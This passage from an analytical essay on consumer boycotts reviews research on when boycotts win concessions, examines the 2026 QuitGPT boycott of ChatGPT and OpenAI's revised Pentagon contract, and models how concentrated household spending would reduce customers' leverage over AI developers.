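Researchers and journalists pick cases like Bud Light because they are dramatic, so the average boycott probably does less. The University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* describes the broadest evidence, which comes from the accounting researcher Danye Wang. Wang combined store-visit records with credit and debit card sales for more than 500 companies from 2018 to 2020. Consumers' attempts to make these companies more socially responsible rarely succeeded, and most people kept shopping where they always had. However, Wang looked at the days and weeks after news coverage, too short a period to catch a slow decline like Tesla's.

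Other findings mostly agree. Tuchman found that Spotify kept gaining subscribers despite a boycott, though it could have grown faster without one. Of these cases, Spotify's is the closest to a chatbot subscription. Bronnenberg and Dubé cite research in which visits to stores changed only slightly and briefly after a group of the stores' chief executives came out for gun control. They also mention that Nike's sales rose by 10% in the quarter after a boycott over its advertising with the football player Colin Kaepernick. Without a comparison group, that figure can't show whether the boycott failed or prevented a larger increase.

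### How often companies give in

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King 2008) examines boycotts of American companies that major newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. NewsOne, drawing on a summary by the Kellogg School, says that 53 of the 144 companies conceded (37%). Scholars Strategy Network puts the same paper's result at 25%, and Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* reports that about 22% of 210 boycotts in a later study ended in a concession. The rates probably differ because the researchers counted different companies and concessions. A fair summary is that between a fifth and slightly more than a third of boycotts led to concessions.

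Some of the concessions were substantial. In 2001 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson led a boycott of Toyota over an ad showing a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem set into his tooth. Toyota withdrew the ad and promised to raise its spending on minorities by 35% (King 2011, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*). Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, left President Trump's business council shortly after a boycott of the company.

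Companies were more likely to concede when newspapers covered the boycott heavily, and coverage mattered more if the company's reputation had recently declined. A recent fall in sales made no significant difference. King concluded that boycotts work mainly by damaging reputations and may not need to affect sales.

This is good evidence for the reputation channel, but the test doesn't fully support the conclusion about sales. King examined whether companies whose sales had been falling before the boycott gave in more readily, which doesn't show how managers reacted to customers who left because of the boycott. Managers may also fear heavy news coverage because they expect it to drive customers away, in which case the coverage influences them by threatening sales.

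Share prices suggest that investors expect boycotts to do some damage. The Kellogg School of Management reports that King found an average fall of half a percent when campaigners announced a boycott. If the boycott endured, the price fell by a further 0.7% for each day of national coverage. For a company worth $50 billion, half a percent is $250 million, which could easily exceed the profit it would lose if some customers stayed away for a few months. But heavily covered boycotts may involve worse misconduct, and investors could be reacting to that.

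King's 2011 paper examined what makes boycotts attract media coverage and lower share prices. Formal organisations, public demonstrations and celebrity endorsements all increased coverage but had no effect on the share price. Large companies were vulnerable to both coverage and falls in share price. Companies with money to spare had some protection against the latter. A good reputation protected a company from investors' reactions at first but attracted more coverage.

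King also found that continuing coverage led to further falls in share price, and that an initial fall slightly increased later coverage.

King's data end in 2005, before social media made it easy for anyone to call for a boycott. King told Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research that companies now face so many boycotts that each may have less effect, because people can't pay attention to any single controversy for long. A company might therefore do better to wait for attention to fade.

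### Improving the image without changing the conduct

Companies can also respond to bad publicity by producing good publicity. After a religious group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television programmes the group found offensive, the company paid for newspaper advertisements declaring its support for traditional American values on television.

McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, measured how often companies respond to boycotts by publicizing good works, such as disaster relief or gifts to education. They found 221 cases of boycotted companies in six national newspapers and counted each company's press releases about such works in the six months before and the six months after the boycott began. They then paired each company with one that faced no boycott but was similar in size, reputation and number of earlier press releases of this kind.

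The boycotted companies' average rose from 2.4 such releases to 3.4, while the matched companies' average fell from 2.6 to about 2.4. After adjusting for how many press releases each company issued overall, this was an increase of about 55% relative to the matched companies. The effect is clear but small, at one extra press release in six months. Each additional newspaper article about the boycott raised the rate by about 12%.

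None of the press releases mentioned the boycott that preceded them. McDonnell and King think this is deliberate, because answering the accusation would draw attention to it and lend it weight. Talking about hurricane relief lets a company repair its image without changing the practice that people objected to. Companies with excellent reputations that had already publicised many good works increased their releases least, apparently because they felt safe.

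In terms of the supermarket game, good publicity is a cheap way to reduce R, the damage that continues until the company gives way. If a campaign costs the chain $12 million in reputation and the disputed practice earns $10 million, the managers should concede. But if $1 million of charitable publicity reduces the damage to $8 million, they should pay for it and keep the practice. The reputation channel is therefore weakest where a company can draw attention away from the disputed practice.

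Slower changes are harder to classify. *How Do Activists Create Change?* reports that the share of companies with a board committee on social responsibility rose from about 13% in 1993 to 28% in 2009, and that the share publishing a report on the subject rose from almost none to 26%. King and the other researchers see these changes as openings that activists can use later. A committee may give critics somebody to talk to, but a company can create one without meeting any of their demands.

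### Threats that never become public

All these studies start from boycotts that somebody announced and a newspaper reported, so they miss some failures and some successes. McDonnell and King think companies probably ignored the boycotts that got little or no coverage. If a company gives in as soon as it is threatened, as in the supermarket game, there is no boycott for a newspaper to report.

These gaps distort the concession rate in opposite directions, so King's rates could be too high or too low. Suppose newspapers report 100 boycotts and 25 of them win concessions. If another 400 went unreported and all failed, the true rate is 5%. If the only missing cases are 100 companies that quietly gave in to boycott threats, it is 62.5%.

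The Toyota case shows how little can separate a boycott from the threat of one. King's paper describes a boycott that began before the company withdrew its advertisement, whereas NewsOne says that Jackson threatened one. If Toyota had acted a few days sooner and in private, there might be no record of the case.

Quiet concessions could also hide how much sales matter. Imagine that campaigners threaten 100 companies, half of which depend heavily on the angry customers. Forty of those 50 give in privately. The other ten hold out because the disputed practice is unusually valuable to them, and two of them concede after a public boycott. The 50 companies that don't need the customers all ignore the threat, and ten of them concede later because of bad publicity.

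| | Depend on the angry customers | Don't depend on them |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened | 50 | 50 |
| Give in privately | 40 | 0 |
| Face a public boycott | 10 | 50 |
| Concede after the boycott | 2 | 10 |
| Concession rate among public boycotts | 20% | 20% |
| Concession rate among all threats | 84% | 20% |

Depending on customers makes companies more than four times as likely to concede, but a researcher who saw only the public boycotts would conclude that it makes no difference. Similarly, a fall in sales may have had no significant effect in King's sample because the companies that most needed customers had already settled. The sample could understate the effect of reputation too, since companies worried about their image might also settle early. King's results therefore show that bad publicity can win concessions, but not that it matters more than spending.

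Companies may also prepare before a boycott starts. McDonnell and King note that some may have begun issuing favourable press releases while campaigners were still threatening a boycott. King similarly argued in 2011 that a company expecting a boycott can reach its customers first or win over some of the boycott's likely supporters. This is harder when the complaint comes from an unfamiliar group, as when Dallas police officers boycotted Warner Records in 1992 over the song "Cop Killer".

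### The conditions for success

The evidence suggests that some conditions help a boycott drive customers away, and others help it win concessions from the company. For several of these conditions, the evidence comes from a single case or dataset.

| Condition | Helps with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can easily switch to something similar | Reducing sales | Bud Light and Tesla, with Goya as the contrast |
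| Other people can see what customers buy | Reducing sales | A natural experiment on conspicuous products, which measured support for a brand; Tesla and Bud Light fit |
| The company's main customers share the grievance | Reducing sales | Tesla only; Goya shows that it isn't enough |
| No buycott replaces the lost customers | Reducing sales | Goya compared with Bud Light |
| Shops stop giving the product space | Making the loss last | Bud Light only |
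| News coverage is heavy | Winning a concession | King's sample of American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 |
| The company's reputation has recently declined | Winning a concession, when coverage is heavy | The same sample |
| Conceding would bring customers back | Winning a concession | The logic of the supermarket game; Bud Light shows how it can fail |

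## The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT

ChatGPT met several of these conditions in early 2026. Its users could switch to Claude or Gemini in minutes, and the boycott attracted heavy news coverage. OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract that angered many customers, and three days later, on March 2, it added limits on surveillance to the contract. But employees, journalists and lawyers had also criticised the contract that weekend, so the timing alone doesn't show that customers caused the change.

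### QuitGPT and Resist and Unsubscribe

The QuitGPT campaign began in January 2026. In the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers told Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, that a political donation had prompted them to act. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. Brockman told Wired that he donated to support the wider AI industry, MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reports.

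The organisers also objected to the immigration agency ICE screening job applicants with a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. In early February QuitGPT criticised OpenAI for preparing to put adverts in ChatGPT, lobbying for rapid data centre construction and abandoning its nonprofit mission. But its only condition for ending the boycott was that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's political fund.

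Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, started a much broader boycott, Resist and Unsubscribe, after immigration agents shot and killed a nurse in January. It asked people to cancel subscriptions or delete apps from ten technology companies, including OpenAI, Amazon, Apple and Google. *Your spend as a 'weapon'* (Stoller, 2026) reports that a counter on Galloway's website put the lost revenue at $248 million a year.

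Galloway calculated the $248 million figure from page views, assuming that 5% of visitors each cancelled two subscriptions worth a combined $30 a month. The figure implies about 13.8 million page views and 690,000 people cancelling. If only 1% had cancelled, the total would be about $50 million. Nobody has published a count of cancellations. Galloway said that the companies' staff were discussing the campaign in product meetings and cafeterias, but that it wasn't "a discussion yet at a board level".

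Lucy Atkinson, who studies advertising at the University of Texas, told NPR that she doubted Galloway's campaign because it is hard for people to give up ten companies whose products they use every day. Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian who promoted QuitGPT early on, argued that effective boycotts are narrow and easy, and gave Bud Light as an example. He wrote in *Quit ChatGPT* (2026) that leaving ChatGPT would take ten seconds. According to QuitGPT's organisers, Galloway later turned his whole campaign against ChatGPT.

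### The Pentagon contract

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract of its own until late February. It wanted written guarantees that the military wouldn't use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose targets without human control. The Trump administration refused and declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI then took its place:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday, February 27 | Anthropic loses its contract, and hours later OpenAI announces one |
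| Saturday, February 28 | OpenAI publishes excerpts from its contract; Claude reaches the top of Apple's US app chart |
| Over the weekend | Leaks appear about how OpenAI won the contract |
| Monday, March 2 | OpenAI publishes additional clauses |
| Tuesday, March 3 | QuitGPT supporters protest outside OpenAI's headquarters |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits. But The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*, citing the New York Times, reports that he approached the Pentagon a day after it gave Anthropic an ultimatum. Within 24 hours OpenAI and the Pentagon had a framework that allowed "all lawful use", the wording Anthropic had been trying to avoid. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that, according to a US official, OpenAI and xAI had both accepted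 a compromise that Anthropic rejected.

### How many people left ChatGPT

Americans deleted the ChatGPT app 295% more often on February 28 than on the day before, according to Sensor Tower. This figure compares daily deletions, not the share of users who left. If 10,000 of an app's 10 million users delete it on a normal day, a 295% rise brings that to 39,500, or about 0.4% of users instead of 0.1%.

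From February 28 to March 3, deletions averaged three times their level over the previous month. In the example, four days at that rate would mean an extra 80,000 deletions, or 0.8% of users.

The number of Americans using ChatGPT fell by 13% that Saturday and by another 5% on Sunday. Many people use it for work or study, so part of this was probably an ordinary weekend dip. US daily users were down by only 2% from the previous week. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on Monday, March 2, but use would normally recover after a weekend, so this is weak evidence that people elsewhere ignored the boycott.

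Deletions are also a poor guide to lost revenue. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can keep using ChatGPT on the website. Some people who deleted the app may have rarely used it.

Bonifield (2026) reported in *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* that, according to Sensor Tower, deletions of the app were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April. Some of this increase came from ChatGPT's growth. It had 78% more monthly users in April than a year earlier, so each user was only about 30% more likely to delete it. In March, the deletion rate per user was probably two to three times the previous year's, which suggests that most of the surge had passed within two months.

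Over the same period, ChatGPT's growth slowed from 168% a year in January to 78% in April. Its downloads rose by 14%, while Claude's grew elevenfold.

### Where Claude's new users came from

In the United States, Claude gained far more daily users than ChatGPT lost. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), by the app-tracking firm Apptopia, puts Claude's share of daily users among the seven leading chatbot apps at about 4% in February, about 10% in March and 13.1% in April. ChatGPT's share had fallen to 38.1% by April. Total daily use of chatbot apps was 3.8% higher in April than in February.

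These figures allow a rough estimate of where the growth came from. Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* puts ChatGPT's share in February at 42%. For every 100 daily users that month, ChatGPT had 42 and Claude had 4. By April the total had risen to about 104, with roughly 40 on ChatGPT and 14 on Claude, so ChatGPT had lost two or three while Claude had gained about ten. Someone who opens both apps on the same day counts twice, so many of Claude's new users may have kept ChatGPT.

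ChatGPT was also losing market share before the Pentagon contract. Its share of US daily users fell by about three percentage points between January and February, and by about the same amount in March. QuitGPT was already active in February, so it may have contributed to the earlier fall, but the trend began before the campaign. Fortune (2026) reported that in December 2025 visits to Gemini's website rose by 28% while visits to ChatGPT's fell by almost 6%.

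Claude's rise began before the contract too. It ranked 124th in Apple's US app chart on January 28 and had climbed most of the way to the top by February 22. The dispute with the Pentagon probably contributed to the rest of the climb. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 28% on February 27 and by another 25% the next day, which fits a buycott by people rewarding Anthropic for its refusal. Anthropic had also recently made switching easier by letting users import the information another chatbot had stored about them.

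OpenAI missed its revenue target for the first quarter of 2026, but The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* mainly attributes this to competition. It also mentions concern about subscribers cancelling, who could include boycotters. OpenAI had already missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, before QuitGPT existed.

Hale reported in June that ChatGPT's share of the world market had fallen below 50% for the first time (*ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026). At the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4%, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, according to Sensor Tower figures in IT之家's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026). ChatGPT still had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, over four times as many as Claude.

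ChatGPT also kept growing despite the customers who left. In February it had about 900 million weekly users. By August OpenAI (2026) reported more than one billion for its products, and by November ChatGPT had 1.2 billion. Paying subscribers rose from about 50 million around the time of the boycott to more than 100 million. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott, as Spotify might have in Tuchman's research.

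### What QuitGPT counted

QuitGPT's own totals are much larger than its estimate of the subscriptions it ended:

| When | Number | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| February | 17,000 | Pledges on the website |
| Mid-February | 700,000 | Supporters, including people who only spread the word |
| Early March | 2.5 million | People who cancelled, pledged to leave or shared the campaign |
| By May | 4.5 million | People who joined through social media or the petition |
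| By May | 200,000 | Subscriptions that the organisers believe they ended directly |

The 700,000 figure reported by Futurism counted people who "shared on social media or joined on quitgpt.org", according to a footnote on QuitGPT's website. The 2.5 million figure in FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) also counts both people who had cancelled and people who had only shared a post. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have made up less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

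MediaPost reported that 1.5 million people cancelled paid subscriptions. This is hard to reconcile with the organisers' later estimate of 200,000, which was about 4% of the people they counted as having joined and 0.4% of ChatGPT's subscribers. Psst.org hadn't verified that estimate, but the organisers had no reason to understate their success, so their estimate is more believable than the claim in the interview's introduction that over four million people had cancelled. However, it leaves out anyone who left ChatGPT because of the Pentagon contract without hearing of QuitGPT.

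### What the new clauses changed

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the original clauses and the ones it added on March 2:

| Issue | Original terms | Change on March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Data bought from companies | No specific limit | The surveillance ban covers it |
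| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | No specific exclusion | They need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services |
| Autonomous weapons | AI may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | None |
| Other military uses | Allowed for "all lawful purposes" | None |

The clause on bought data was the most substantial concession. Companies sell records from phones and fitness apps, which the government can use to learn where people go without collecting the data itself. The legality of such purchases had been unclear, and Anthropic had reportedly sought similar protection in its own negotiations.

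Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the surveillance terms "a significant improvement" but said they didn't address autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that officials describe as accidental, and the new clauses protect only Americans. OpenAI could still serve the NSA by signing another agreement.

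The contract's limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law or military policy already requires human control. OpenAI replies that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself, while its models run only in the cloud. It also argues that the contract applies the law and policy in force when it was signed, so the Department can't loosen the limit by rewriting its own policy.

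Outsiders can't fully check these assurances, because OpenAI published only excerpts of the contract. Some of its staff joined independent analysts in asking for outside lawyers to read the whole document. OpenAI can end the contract if the Department breaks its terms, and says its own engineers and software will watch for violations.

The new clauses did not address political donations, QuitGPT's original grievance. The organisers later also demanded that OpenAI refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI partly met the surveillance demand and kept the contract.

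### Whether customers caused the change

OpenAI could see customers leaving long before Sensor Tower published its figures, so managers may well have reacted to cancellations over the weekend. Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", which suggests he was at least worried about the company's image. But he wrote this in a message to staff, many of whom had objected to the deal themselves.

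Many employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote in a post that drew nearly 500,000 views that he didn't think "this deal was worth it". Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, said the original terms left too many questions open, particularly about the new kinds of surveillance that AI makes possible. He supported the revised terms but argued that the public shouldn't have to rely on trusting AI companies or intelligence agencies.

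The Decoder attributes the speed of the retreat mainly to the leaks, which described OpenAI pursuing the contract while Anthropic was still negotiating. It also mentions complaints from staff and customers switching to Claude. These all happened within the same few days, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. The protest outside OpenAI's headquarters can't have caused the new clauses, because it took place the day after OpenAI published them.

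The content of the concession fits pressure from staff and legal critics better than an attempt to satisfy the boycott's organisers. Before that weekend, QuitGPT had mainly demanded an end to donations, while lawyers and researchers were asking for tighter wording on surveillance. OpenAI changed the wording but not the donations. However, many customers by then also shared the concern about surveillance.

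OpenAI also gave up little by making the change. According to the company, the Department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had never planned to use the models for it. Managers in the supermarket game must either keep a disputed practice or give it up, but OpenAI could give up a small part and keep the rest. If the contract was worth $100 million to OpenAI and the new clauses cost it $1 million, pressure that would cost it $2 million would be enough to win the clauses but far too little to end the contract.

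Customers probably contributed to the change in terms, mostly by adding to the bad publicity. There is no good evidence that lost subscriptions alone would have changed the terms, and staff objections and leaks are at least as plausible an explanation. QuitGPT's organisers credit pressure from both the public and employees.

OpenAI's response to an earlier complaint was much easier to attribute to customer pressure. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested that the new model lacked the personality they had become attached to. Altman soon announced that GPT-4o would return for paying users, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). In October he promised a new version with more of GPT-4o's personality.

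*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined what these users wrote. Some had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it, and one called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". OpenAI could satisfy them by selling them something they wanted, whereas giving up a Pentagon contract to satisfy boycotters would mean losing another customer. The company's quick response over GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to demands about its conduct.

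### Switching to a rival or refusing all AI

QuitGPT's organisers told Psst.org that they were "not an anti-AI movement". They mostly asked people to leave one company, which made the boycott easy to join and helped that company's rivals. Suppose developer A has 600 customers and developer B has 400. If 60 of A's customers move to B, A's lead shrinks from 200 to 80, but if they give up AI altogether, it shrinks only to 140. Switching therefore does more harm than quitting AI to a developer that fears falling behind.

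Switching to a rival works only if the rival behaves better. A customer who left OpenAI over the Pentagon's terms gained nothing by moving to Grok, because xAI had accepted the same terms. Anthropic had refused them, but within days its chief executive was negotiating with the Pentagon again, according to a Financial Times report cited by MediaPost. Customers who want to reward a developer for its conduct need to keep checking whether that conduct has changed.

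Individuals can also press their institutions to switch. In Edinburgh, one QuitGPT supporter collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth more than $1 million a year. The supplier would lose about the same revenue if 4,200 people cancelled $20-a-month plans. Organisers are active at several American universities and want to set up clubs in high schools across Minnesota.

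Switching doesn't help with objections that apply to every developer. Ethical Consumer recommends avoiding other AI platforms as well as ChatGPT because of the electricity and water that data centres use. In *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025), teachers around the world rejected any use of generative AI in schools and colleges. They say it damages students' ability to think and act for themselves, and object to its use of pirated work and exploited labour.

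The boycott that Marcus called for in September 2026 also covers all generative AI. He thinks human extinction is unlikely but worries about catastrophes such as AI-made pathogens or attacks on critical infrastructure. He wants companies to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that people can't trust to follow instructions, and to stop giving it internet access. He would end the boycott once developers had "their house in order".

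Marcus is demanding far more than a change to a contract. The models he wants to pause bring in nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and much of it comes from businesses. Even if every household stopped paying, the companies would lose less by ignoring the boycott than by withdrawing those models. A household boycott alone is therefore unlikely to make them agree, though it could show politicians that the public wants a pause. Marcus calls it a last resort.

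He expects critics to object that an American pause would let China get ahead, and answers that the two countries should make a deal. Consumers can't negotiate one, so this part of his plan depends on governments however many people join the boycott. A boycott of a single American company avoids much of this problem because customers can switch to another American developer.

Some opponents have protested more directly. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in August police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after a two-hour occupation. But few people seem to have given up AI altogether. Sensor Tower expected people to spend about 36 billion hours in AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier, and ChatGPT's weekly users kept increasing after Marcus called for a boycott.

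## How much leverage is lost when spending concentrates

Most users stayed with ChatGPT in 2026, but the boycott produced enough figures to estimate how much revenue customers could take from OpenAI. A simple formula shows how much smaller that threat would be if ordinary households did less of the spending:

annual revenue at risk = R × h × s × q

If the lower 80% of households withdraw part of their spending, a developer loses R × h × s × q in annual revenue. R is the developer's total annual revenue, h is the share that households pay, s is the share of household revenue that comes from the lower 80%, and q is the fraction of their spending that they withdraw. Suppose a developer takes in $10 billion a year, households pay half of it, and the lower 80% pay 60% of that half. If they withdraw 5% of their spending, the developer loses $10 billion × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.05 = $150 million.

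Managers compare the loss with the cost of giving in, which is C. They care about profit rather than revenue, so let m be the profit in each dollar of lost revenue. Let D be the damage from bad publicity (R in the supermarket game). They concede when:

m × R × h × s × q + D > C

The left-hand side should include only losses that a concession would reverse. Bud Light's brewer had little to gain by apologising once its customers had settled on other beers.

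### The ChatGPT boycott in dollars

At the end of March, OpenAI (2026) reported revenue of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year at that rate. If 1.5 million people had cancelled $20-a-month plans, it would have lost $360 million a year, or 1.5% of its annualized revenue.

*'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reported that the campaign's 1.5 million figure also counted people who had only shared boycott messages or signed up on the website, so it is best treated as an upper limit on cancellations. The organisers reported 17,000 pledges early on and later estimated that they had ended 200,000 subscriptions. Alberto imagined 10 million people leaving, 5% of them paying customers, which would be 500,000 cancellations.

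How long people stay away matters as much as how many leave. The University of Iowa reports that visits to criticised retailers almost always returned to normal within six weeks of the first news coverage. The last column shows what OpenAI would lose if its subscribers came back that quickly:

| Cancellations | Loss over a year | Share of run rate | Loss over six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | $4 million | 0.02% | $0.5 million |
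| 200,000 | $48 million | 0.2% | $6 million |
| 500,000 | $120 million | 0.5% | $14 million |
| 1.5 million | $360 million | 1.5% | $42 million |

The Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI would have lost that much revenue if about 833,000 subscribers had stayed away for a year. That is only 1.7% of the 50 million subscribers it had at the time, but four times the boycott organisers' own estimate. Giving up the contract could also have cost OpenAI more than $200 million, since the government had just declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing its terms. OpenAI instead added clauses to the contract, which cost it far less.

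Shell faced a similar calculation in 1995, when it planned to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage buoy, in the North Atlantic. *Voting with your Pocketbook* (Diermeier and Van Mieghem, 2008) recounts that German motorists boycotted Shell's petrol stations and cut sales there by up to 40%. Shell gave up the plan, at an extra cost of about $60 million. German motorists supplied only part of Shell's global revenue, but so many joined the boycott that the loss was large compared with the cost of conceding. A group that supplies a small share of a company's revenue can therefore still win if enough of its members take part and the company can meet the demand cheaply.

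### When households supply less of the revenue

A loss of $360 million would have been 2.5% of OpenAI's household revenue, which was then about $14.4 billion a year. The next table assumes that the lower 80% withdraw the same 2.5% and that total revenue stays at $24 billion, so only h and s change. In the first four rows, h falls from 75% (OpenAI's figure for late 2024) to 50% (roughly its figure now), and s falls from 62% to 41%. The last column shows what share of their spending the lower 80% would have to withdraw to put $200 million, the Pentagon contract's value, at risk.

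| Case | h | s | Revenue at risk | Reduction | Withdrawal needed for $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75% | 62% | $279 million | | 1.8% |
| Households pay less of the total | 50% | 62% | $186 million | 33% | 2.7% |
| The lower 80% pay less of the household part | 75% | 41% | $185 million | 34% | 2.7% |
| Both | 50% | 41% | $123 million | 56% | 4.1% |
| Labour share falls to 30% | 50% | 31% | $93 million | 67% | 5.4% |
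| Labour share falls to zero and developers sell mostly to businesses | 20% | 16% | $19 million | 93% | 26% |

Each change alone cuts the revenue at risk by about a third. Together they cut it by more than half, because the formula multiplies their effects.

The fall in s from 62% to 41% is illustrative, because the two values come from competing measures of total spending in roughly the same years. The Dallas Fed estimates imply that the lower 80%'s share fell from 47% in the 1990s to 43% in the 2020s, which would cut the revenue at risk by about 9%. OpenAI's shift toward business customers cut the revenue at risk by a third in two years. So far, the shift toward business customers has reduced households' share of the revenue far more than the concentration of spending has.

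The last two rows use the AI scenarios from earlier. They assume that people own capital as unequally as they own shares today and that the top fifth saves 20% of its income. The last row also sets h at 20%, close to the most that households could supply at Anthropic today. In that case, more than a quarter of the lower 80%'s spending would have to disappear before the loss matched the Pentagon contract, compared with less than a fiftieth at the start.

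Whether a smaller threat changes a decision depends on how much the practice at issue is worth to the company. Suppose 40 cents of each lost dollar is profit and bad publicity costs another $50 million. The company then stands to lose $162 million in the first row and $99 million in the fourth. Managers would give up a practice worth $150 million in the first row but keep it in the fourth. They would give up a practice worth $80 million in both rows and keep one worth $300 million in both.

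Subscriptions may also respond to incomes less smoothly than total spending does. Suppose 100 people have $20 plans and 67 of them are in the lower 80%, so s is 67%. If incomes double in the top fifth and stay flat for everyone else, total spending becomes much more concentrated, but perhaps nobody cancels and s doesn't change. If 13 of the 67 lose their jobs and cancel, the lower 80% make up 54 of the remaining 87 subscribers, and s falls to 62%. With flat-price plans, households would therefore lose leverage mainly when people could no longer afford $20 a month or saw no use for the product.

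### When the company grows faster than its household revenue

The table holds total revenue constant, but OpenAI's has grown rapidly. At the end of 2024 it was taking in $1 billion a quarter, about 75% of it from consumers, so household revenue ran at about $3 billion a year. By November 2026, households supplied half of a $50 billion run rate, or $25 billion a year. Even if the lower 80%'s share of household spending, s, had fallen from 62% to 41% in those two years, the amount they paid would have risen from $1.9 billion to $10.3 billion a year.

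If the cost of a concession stayed fixed, as with a single $200 million contract, these households would now have more than five times as much leverage over OpenAI, because they could withhold more than five times as much revenue. But OpenAI's total revenue grew twelvefold, and if the value of a disputed practice grew as fast, they would have less than half their earlier leverage over it. This probably applies to practices that bring in much of a developer's revenue, such as selling AI that replaces staff. Ordinary households could therefore lose leverage over the decisions that affect their incomes, even while gaining it over a developer's contracts.

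The same reasoning applies to the last row of the table. A developer with revenue of about $350 billion, seven times OpenAI's current run rate, would still receive as much from the lower 80% as in the first row, but that money would matter much less to it.

### Richer people boycott more

So far q has been the same for everyone, but surveys consistently find that people with higher incomes are more likely to boycott. In a June 2025 Ipsos poll, households earning at least $100,000 were 50% more likely to stop buying from a company they disagreed with than those earning $50,000 or less, according to Axios' *Democrats more likely than Republicans to boycott brands, new survey* (2025). Older YouGov figures in MarketingCharts' *2 in 3 Americans Believe Boycotts Are Effective* show that 43% of people earning under $40,000 had boycotted a business, compared with 67% of those earning more than $80,000.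 Morning Consult's *Which Global Consumers Pose Boycott Risks in Response to U.S. Tariffs?* (2025) found that the pattern extends beyond the US, with higher-income consumers across 11 large markets having the greatest potential to boycott US companies.

The largest survey found a smaller difference. Morning Consult's *Boycott Risk & Brand Exposure* (2026) covered 512,262 American adults, of whom 38% said they had boycotted a brand over social issues. People earning at least $100,000 made up 21% of boycotters and 17% of all adults, which implies that about 47% of them had boycotted a brand, against 36% of everyone else. Boycotters were also better educated, with 55% having less than a college education, compared with 64% of all adults.

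If richer people boycott more, concentration could increase the share of spending that boycotters control. The $100,000 group makes up about a fifth of Morning Consult's sample, so it can stand in for the top fifth. With s at 62%, people who have boycotted control 40% of all spending, with 22 points in the lower 80% and 18 in the top fifth. With s at 41%, they control 43%, with 15 points in the lower 80% and 28 in the top fifth. Companies would then face at least as much consumer pressure as before, but more of it would come from richer consumers.

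These surveys asked whether people had ever boycotted anything, not how much spending they withdrew. People also exaggerate. In the Ipsos poll, 53% said they would be less likely to buy from a company whose stance they disagreed with, while 30% said they had actually stopped.

### Why poorer people boycott less

Having less money is one possible reason. In Ipsos' *It's not easy to boycott, even if you want to*, 27% of boycotters said they couldn't afford the alternatives, and 61% had cut back but found it impossible to stop altogether. Cost should matter less for chatbots, since someone who cancels a $20-a-month plan can use a rival's free version and save $240 a year.

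Another explanation is that poorer people doubt their purchases make any difference. *Stratified consumer activism* (Vieites, Fernandes and Thompson, 2026) tested this explanation in four studies. The first used World Values Survey data from nearly 300,000 respondents in 99 countries. People with more education, a higher social class and a higher income rank were more likely to have joined a boycott, and the difference was significant in 69 of the countries. The overall effect was small, at 0.15 standard deviations.

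To rule out price differences, the researchers then asked 504 people to imagine that their favourite fast-food chain had discriminated against staff or damaged the environment, and that similarly priced chains were nearby. People of lower status were still slightly less willing to switch. In a third study, Americans who imagined themselves near the bottom of society rated their willingness to boycott at 2.69 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who imagined themselves near the top. But the researchers also had them write about what they could and couldn't buy in that position, so the exercise may have made them think about money as much as influence.

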